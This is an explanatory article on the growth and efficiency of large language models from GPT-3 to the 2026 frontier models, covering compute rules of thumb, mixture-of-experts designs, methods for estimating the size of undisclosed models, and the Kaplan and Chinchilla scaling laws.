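# Larger and More Efficient AI Models after ChatGPT and GPT-4: Why Developers Build Them, How Fast They Arrive, and Whether Society Can Keep Up

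## Background: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and how language models are built

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. OpenAI, an American company, brought them to a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a much more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Since then, OpenAI and its competitors have built models with more parameters and used more computing power to do so, while also reducing the computing needed for a given task. How these two aims fit together depends on what a language model is and what it costs to train and run.

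### What a language model does

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, parts of longer words, and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of training text came to 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about seven-tenths of a word. To produce a reply, the software picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. Running a trained model this way is called inference.

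Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by large grids of numbers. The numbers in those grids are the model's parameters. Training adjusts them from random starting values, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The layers also use an operation called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens, so a name on the first page can affect a prediction on the third.

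Kaplan and colleagues estimate a model's number of parameters as about 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the total as 175 billion.

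### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they feed it a very large amount of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that come next, and adjust every parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. This reduces the model's error, called the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

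GPT-3's pretraining covered 300 billion tokens. Training adjusted all 175 billion parameters once every 3.2 million tokens, or roughly 94,000 times in total. Three-fifths of the text came from a filtered archive of web pages, and the rest from a smaller, better selection of web pages, from books and from Wikipedia. Brown and colleagues drew more heavily on the sources they thought better, so the training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the large web archive. Nobody programmed the model to translate or to answer trivia questions, yet it could do both to some degree. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of one set of trivia questions correctly with no examples in its input and 71.2% with a few, without any change to its parameters.

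A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and OpenAI (2022) described how this worked for ChatGPT. People the company called AI trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model further on these. The trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies, and then adjusted the chatbot towards replies with higher scores, repeating the process several times. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It passes on the trainers' tastes as well as their judgement. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

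### The arithmetic of training and inference

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed. This costs twice as much as the forward pass, because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results. Two plus four makes six, and hence the two rules of thumb:

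Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

For GPT-3, the first rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues reported 3.14 × 10²³. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years to do that many. The second rule gives 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A 500-word answer is about 700 tokens, so it takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, roughly a billionth of the compute used in training.

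The rules also show when running a model has used as much computation as training it. Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, so a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, reaches that point after processing 900 billion tokens for its users. That is about 1.3 billion answers of 500 words, not counting the users' own text. A popular product can pass that volume quickly, though a research model may never come near it.

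Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and both rules then count only these active parameters. T5, a Google model from 2019, sends each token through only half of its 11 billion parameters, so Brown and colleagues counted 3 FLOP per parameter per training token for it instead of 6. Mixture-of-experts models typically use a much smaller share, because they contain many parallel blocks of parameters and route each token through a few of them. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, would need about 10¹¹ FLOP per token when generating text. That is less than a third of GPT-3's figure, though the hardware must still hold all 1 trillion parameters in memory.

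Both rules are approximations, and their main omission is the compute used for attention, which grows with the length of the text. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens, and at that length the omitted compute is under 2% of the total, according to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. In a model of the same shape, if every layer attended to the whole text, the omitted compute would equal the rest at about 147,000 tokens. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) derives correction terms for long texts and small models, and these terms shrink toward zero as the parameter count grows. Researchers still use the simple version. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for example, applies the factor of 6, with the caveat that actual compute varies with the implementation. The training rule also covers only a single pretraining run, so it excludes failed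 experiments and post-training.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, rather than by building a new and larger model. ChatGPT was new in its conversational form, its post-training, and its free availability to anyone. In its announcement, OpenAI compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT, a sibling model trained to follow single instructions. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, and offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI also warned in the announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

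Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review) that OpenAI staff thought of ChatGPT's release as a "research preview" of two-year-old technology, and that nobody there had prepared for a mass success.

GPT-4, four months later, was a new model. It accepted images as well as text, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes its safer responses to six months of repeated post-training. The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew the most attention:

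| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (about 10th percentile) | 298 (about 90th percentile) |
| AP Calculus BC, graded 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, graded 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

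The percentiles are OpenAI's own estimates, and the gains were uneven, with none in English literature. The difference was smaller in ordinary use than on the bar exam. On 5,214 prompts from users, human judges who did not know which model had written which response preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time.

Two other findings in the report mattered more to people deciding what to build next. The model scored about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training as after it, which suggests that the exam gains came from pretraining, the phase that uses compute in proportion to parameters and data. OpenAI had also predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from small models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of its compute. Being able to forecast part of the result makes it easier for a developer to justify paying for a very large training run.

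In the report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving "no further details about the architecture (including model size)" or the training compute. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes that GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model with an undisclosed parameter count, and repeats a reported figure of 1.8 trillion, about ten times GPT-3's. Without knowing the model's size or the amount of training data, outsiders could not work out how much of the improvement came from added parameters, added text or better methods.

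GPT-4 gave developers a reason to attempt bigger training runs, while ChatGPT's popularity gave them a reason to make inference cheaper, since they pay for every token of every reply. The Decoder, reporting an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, lists unexpectedly high demand first among four reasons why the models that followed GPT-4 appeared to be smaller than it. Epoch inferred those sizes from speed and price, so the explanation rests on estimates. It fits what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023, when he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end.

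### The leading models in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, followed, and by mid-November the company had replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as a frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company had spent the autumn trying to deliver flagship quality at a fraction of the cost, and that some early testers found the November models tended to get stuck in unproductive loops and to stop before finishing a task.

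Google announced its counterpart, Gemini 4 Argon, on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and it also builds the Gemini Flash line for speed and low cost. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models. Its most capable, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic also makes the Claude Opus line. Several other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, publish open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run the model.

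The developers of the leading closed models charge by the token. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026); GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 at launch. By the rule of thumb, an input token and an output token take the same number of FLOP, so computation alone does not explain the fivefold difference in price. Hardware can process all the tokens of a question together, but it usually has to generate the answer one token at a time, which leaves much of its capacity idle.

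The term "language model" now also covers systems that handle images and computer code, and people use these models differently from the first ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in. In one set of computer tasks described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model needed about 40 minutes per task, little more than half the time its predecessor took. A task that long can use far more tokens than a chat reply, and each token adds to the cost of inference.

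GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, the two Claude models and GPT-6.2 all appeared within eleven weeks. Why do developers keep making their models both larger and more efficient? How fast do new generations arrive if we ignore version numbers? And how does each one affect the people, institutions and laws that have to adjust to it?

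## What "larger" means, and how large frontier models have been

A developer can make a model larger in three ways: by giving it more parameters in total, by using more of them on each token, or by using more compute to train it. GPT-3 was a dense model, meaning that it used all 175 billion of its parameters on every token. In many later models, the number of parameters used per token, called active parameters, is much smaller than the total. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek compares its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters in total, but Llama has about eleven times as many active parameters and so needs about eleven times as much computation per token. DeepSeek reports that its model still scored higher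 on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and code.

Training compute also depends on the amount of text. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia chips for 55 days, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. The rule of thumb for training gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times GPT-3's training compute, even though the model has a fifth as many active parameters, because DeepSeek used 49 times as many tokens. Running 2,048 chips for 55 days comes to 2.7 million chip-hours, which is consistent with the 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports.

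### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each token by itself. A mixture of experts replaces the one large feedforward block with many small ones, the experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 have 256 of them to choose from, and *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives the number chosen for any one token as eight. For a single token in a single layer, the steps are:

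1. A small set of parameters called the router computes a score for each of the 256 experts from the token's list of numbers.
2. The software selects the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the other 248.
3. The eight experts process the token. So does a shared expert, which handles every token.
4. The layer adds the outputs together, giving more weight to experts with higher scores, and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own experts.

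DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts for each token, or one in 32, but about one in 18 of its parameters are active. The share is higher because every token also passes through the attention parts, the shared experts and the first few layers, which are dense.

The experts and the router develop a division of work during training; developers don't assign subjects to the experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, those become a bottleneck and the rest learn little. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers DeepSeek's next model series, describes a method for balancing the load across experts, plus a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single stretch of text. In the first few layers of these models, a fixed formula replaces the learned router and chooses experts based only on the token itself, so the same token always goes to the same experts.

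The hardware still has to keep all 671 billion parameters within reach, because the next token may need any of the 256 experts.

### Growth up to GPT-4, and the smaller models of 2024

Language models grew slowly for decades and then very quickly. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected the parameter counts of 238 notable machine-learning systems and found that sizes doubled about every 39 months before 2018 and about every four months from 2018 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had 1,500 times as many and was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Growth after GPT-3 is harder to see, and Villalobos and colleagues found no upward trend among the 27 systems with more than 70 billion parameters.

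GPT-4 then appeared to restore the trend, with a leaked count of 1.8 trillion parameters that OpenAI has never confirmed. Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepted this figure in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* and calculated that, on the earlier trend, the leading models should have reached nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Erdil concluded that they had instead shrunk, to around 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o and around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

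The evidence for the open-weight models is firm, because anyone can count their parameters. Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, both beat the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. Erdil inferred the size of the closed models from their price and speed. Chips must read parameters from memory to produce a token, so a larger model either runs more slowly or needs more hardware. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. Epoch AI modeled the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia chips rented at $3 an hour. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size fitted GPT-4o's speed and price.

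Erdil allowed for an error of a factor of two on that result, and the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. Anthropic served that model at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million tokens. A very well-tuned system might break even at that speed and price with a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil's estimate of 400 billion parameters assumes a healthy profit margin and also relies on the observation that the model hardly slowed down on long texts. The method also uses GPT-4 as its baseline, so if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o is wrong in the same proportion.

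Price is also an imprecise guide to size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) looked at open-weight models, whose sizes are public, and found no consistent relation between price and total parameters. Even models with similar active parameter counts had different prices, and sellers tended to stay close to each model's official price. Speed varied widely between companies hosting the same model. Inferring size from price can probably detect an eightfold difference, as between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it is of little use for detecting a difference of 50%.

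To explain why developers shrank their models, Erdil pointed to the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, a revised scaling law that favoured more data over more parameters, and the new practice of having models write out their reasoning before answering. If a model produces ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, speed matters much more than it did when the model only had to keep pace with a human reader. Developers had also begun to use compute to generate better training text, which adds to the compute used for training without making the model bigger. Meta kept Llama 3 70B at the size of Llama 2 70B and trained it on more tokens, so it was larger than its predecessor only in training compute.

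### How memory limits practical size

Parameters have to be held in fast memory close to the processors that use them. Villalobos and colleagues noted that in 2022 a single chip could hold a 20-billion-parameter model for inference but not a 40-billion-parameter one. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 80 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H100 chip, 141 for the H200 and 180 for the B200. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes one byte, so DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 in a server of eight H100s. Stored in 4 bits, they need 336 gigabytes and fit in that server.

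Joining several servers makes room for a larger model but slows it down. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Nesov used this trade-off to derive a ceiling on model size for each year's hardware. Chips joined by very fast links form a group, such as a server of eight H100s or a cabinet of 72 newer GB200 units. When a model is too big for one group, its layers are split among several, and every token must pass through each group in turn.

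Suppose a chip needs a time T to read all of its memory once, and the model is spread over N groups. Nesov lets the parameters fill half of the memory, while stored data from users' conversations fills the rest. Reading the parameters takes T/2 in each group, or N × T/2 altogether. The conversation data adds T/2 in total however many groups there are, because each group is working on only one Nth of the conversations at any moment. So:

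Time for one pass = (N + 1) × T/2

Nesov's target is 80 tokens a second. A common technique yields about three tokens per pass, so each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. This means N + 1 can be at most 75 milliseconds divided by T, where N is the number of servers and T is the time a chip needs to read its memory. An H100 needs about 20 milliseconds, which allows two servers. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and half of that holds 1.3 trillion parameters at half a byte each. The H200 has more memory but takes 30 milliseconds to read it, which allows only one server and lowers the maximum to 1.1 trillion parameters. Two GB200 cabinets can hold about 27 trillion.

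On these figures, the ceiling hardly moved between 2023 and 2024, then rose more than twentyfold as developers installed the new cabinets. Nesov estimates that the training compute available for a 2024 model would have suited one with 4.2 trillion total parameters, about four times as many as that year's hardware could serve at a good speed. This gives another reason, besides the ones Erdil gave, why the models of 2024 were small. Developers have reason to want more total parameters even if the number of active parameters stays fixed. According to a 2025 paper that Nesov uses, training a model with eight times as many total as active parameters achieves about as much as training a dense model with three times the compute.

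Models can exceed this limit. If the leak is right, GPT-4 was above the limit for 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 can spread its experts over more than one server, an option excluded from the calculation. Developers can also exceed the limit by accepting slower, more expensive models. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could run a model of about 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens a second for roughly $3,000 per million output tokens, 50 times the price of GPT-4. Erdil thought this would be nearly as expensive as hiring a person to do the work.

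### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). No earlier GPT had used less training compute than its predecessor, and OpenAI had been raising the amount about a hundredfold with each whole-number version.

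GPT-4.5 was the last attempt to get a better model mainly by scaling up pretraining, and it disappointed people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says OpenAI probably found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size, but Nesov guesses that it had about 7 trillion parameters, 900 billion of them active. A model that big would have needed five of the eight-chip B200 servers then coming into use, and could have produced at most 44 tokens a second on them.

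A form of post-training for reasoning made GPT-5 possible. The model writes out its working on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and training strengthens the patterns of working that led to correct answers. Before these techniques appeared, around September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that with the new techniques, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In its illustration, which uses round numbers rather than OpenAI's actual spending, a developer might previously have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, it could get the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202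 million to $22 million. The tenfold cut in pretraining is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

Applying the same post-training to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model, but Epoch AI argues that reasoning training takes many trial runs and a lot of specially designed problems. In each trial the model has to generate long answers, which is slow and expensive when the model is large, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. OpenAI was also short of chips. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have meant a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that this would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more, and that OpenAI, which had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, would have had to commit roughly half of them for three months.

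GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence against the value of training compute. OpenAI had found a better way to use additional training compute. The comparison with GPT-4.5 also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 did, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

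The same reasoning led Epoch AI to expect a reversal with GPT-6. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of the pretraining budget, post-training would equal it after eight months, and scaling it further would then take as much compute as scaling pretraining. Epoch AI expected the period in which post-training could grow with relatively little compute to last not much more than a year. Its main doubts were that developers might run short of good training data and practice problems, and that total training compute is hard to define. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, part of the large model's compute arguably counts toward the small one's total.

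### Estimating size from obscure facts

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models without relying on prices or hardware. The method uses obscure facts, such as the year a minor university opened, which a model must have stored because it cannot work them out as it would a sum. Experiments suggest that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows a larger number of obscure facts should have more parameters.

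Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, put together 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. An easy one asks who composed the ballet *Giselle*. Harder ones ask for the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education, or for the specialism of a little-known computer scientist and one of that person's papers. In the first version, from April 2026, Li tested 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line:

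Accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

The line accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy between the models. It can also be used in reverse to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, this gave about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of about 3.2 to 29 trillion. The interval is so wide because of the line's slope: each percentage point of accuracy changes the estimated size by 17%, so a modest change in the scoring can change the estimate substantially.

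Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran Li's code and found two such problems. The first was in the scoring, which took marks off for wrong answers. According to Li's paper, a model's average for a grade could fall below zero, but the code raised any negative average to zero. This lifted the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and made the line flatter. A flatter line turns a high score into a larger size. The second problem was that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. About a quarter of the researchers had a namesake in the records with a substantial body of work. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion and widened the interval to a factor of 5.7. Benjamin and Lawrence warned against trusting that number either. They took the gap between the two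 estimates as a sign that the method is too sensitive to the choices behind it.

Li revised the paper in response, dropping the penalty for wrong answers and removing 89 doubtful questions. The new version uses 93 open-weight models and estimates GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Three reasonable-looking analyses of much the same data have therefore given estimates of 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion. The fitted line is based on very little data above 1 trillion, because the only models that large with publicly known sizes are DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, at about 1 trillion.

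Estimates can also be wrong because some models decline to answer when unsure, and a refusal scores the same as ignorance. On Li's scale, Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 has 538 billion and Opus 4.8 has 236 billion. Li does not believe that Anthropic shrank the model by four-fifths, and points to the later versions' much higher refusal rate. For models that often refuse, the estimate is at best a lower bound.

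The finding that larger models recall more obscure facts held up under the checks, as did a result about mixtures of experts. Across 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in Li's scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. Part of that gap arises because these models have similar active parameter counts. Still, Benjamin and Lawrence found that a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model with 600 billion, and much better than a dense model with 37 billion. Experts that are not used for a given token still add to the facts the model can recall.

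Estimates based on factual knowledge and on prices both make GPT-4o smaller than GPT-4, but they disagree about how much. GPT-4 scored 68.6% in Li's revised test and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters on the revised line. Those figures differ by a factor of 1.6, while the price-based estimates differ by a factor of 8. Li's figure for GPT-4 is also only a third of the leaked one. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses a related signal, how accurately a model can continue well-known texts, and claims only lower bounds. Those bounds rose steeply from one generation to the next for some developers and stayed under a fixed limit for others, so there may be no single industry trend.

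### The larger models of 2026

The best evidence that models are growing again comes from developers who publish their models' sizes. DeepSeek's models grew from 236 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V2 to 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3 and 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a sevenfold rise in about two years. Only estimates are available for the sizes of closed models.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Basis |
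|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | Leak, never confirmed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Estimate from price and speed, Erdil |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Estimate from price and speed, Erdil |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | about 7 trillion | Guess from likely training compute, Nesov |
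| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) | Estimate from facts recalled, Li |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | Estimate from facts recalled, Li |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | Estimate from facts recalled, Li |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | unknown | Undisclosed |

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, notes that Anthropic disclosed neither the parameter count nor the architecture. A rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters circulated widely. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* traced it to a report on a gadget site and found no statement from Anthropic behind it. Nesov reaches the same figure for a large 2026 model from training compute. About 200,000 H100 chips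 running for three months at 40% of their peak speed would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which suits a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and 10 trillion in total. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 is probably such a model, but this is a calculation of what a developer could sensibly have built, and nobody has measured the model itself. Li's interval for Fable 5 just includes 10 trillion.

Estimates of training compute are just as unsettled. Josh You told Transformer in 2025 not to expect a run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027, a year later than Nesov's calculation implies. In an undated summary, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

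OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, and neither Li's estimates nor Nesov's cover it. When it announced the model, OpenAI credited years of research and large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of a return to bigger training runs but does not confirm it, because OpenAI gave no compute figure to compare with GPT-4.5's.

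Erdil made two forecasts in December 2024 that can be checked against these numbers. One gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-5 arrived a little later than that. Li's central estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are between 2 and 3 trillion parameters, above the leaked figure for GPT-4, though every interval extends well below it. A fairer comparison is with the 620 billion that Li's own line gives for GPT-4, and all three estimates are at least three times that. Nesov disagrees about OpenAI and thinks GPT-5.1 probably came from the same pretraining run as GPT-4o, which would make it much smaller than GPT-4. The forecast was probably right for the industry, but it remains uncertain for OpenAI, whose models prompted it.

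Erdil's other forecast gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation arrived, a period that runs to 2028. Li's central estimates rise by a factor of 2.3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, well within that limit so far. Nesov expects models to reach 240 trillion parameters by 2028, once Nvidia's next large cabinets are in place and developers have the compute to train models that fill them. Growth on that scale would exceed Erdil's tenfold limit.

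## What added parameters, data and compute buy

Scaling laws give developers most of their reason to expect a better model before they pay for a training run ten times larger than the last one. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, training tokens and compute. These laws summarise experiments and do not follow from any accepted theory. It is still unclear why the loss falls so regularly, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

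### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law, in which every doubling of the parameters lowers the loss by the same percentage. For models with plenty of training text:

Loss is proportional to 1 / parameters^0.076

Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076, or 0.95), and doubling the amount of text cut it by about 6%. The shape of the model hardly mattered, since the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

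A 5% cut in loss is small, and halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. The finding was valuable because the trends were regular. They held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must eventually.

The same experiments suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but train it on fewer than twice as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues reasoned that larger models learn more from each token, so the best use of compute was to train a very large model and stop early. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that this advice looks odd at first, because extra data lowered the loss faster than extra parameters did. GPT-3 fits the advice, with only 1.7 training tokens per parameter.

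### The Chinchilla formula

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team, at Google's DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. It traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan to the preset schedule by which developers shrink the size of each parameter adjustment during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models. A model measured halfway through a long schedule has not yet had its final small adjustments, so it performs worse than one trained on a schedule planned for that length. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, and led Kaplan's advice to favour larger models.

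Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. For example, many words could follow "She opened the". The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows.

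The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the coloured points in one of its graphs and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The original team had rounded its constants too far, and its fitting software had stopped too soon. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones give about 20, in line with the 2022 paper's two other methods. Some of the new constants are still imprecise, and B has a standard error of 1,293.

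The formula shows why parameters and data should grow together. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so making the model 1% larger takes as much extra compute as training it on 1% more tokens. The larger model reduces the parameter term by about 0.35% of its value, and the extra tokens reduce the data term by about 0.37% of its value. If one term is much larger than the other, the extra compute is better used to reduce that term. At the best split, the two reductions are the same size, and because 0.35 and 0.37 are so close, the two terms must then be nearly equal. To keep them equal as compute grows, a developer has to raise N and D at nearly the same rate. With the corrected constants, the best split for ten times the compute is 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens.

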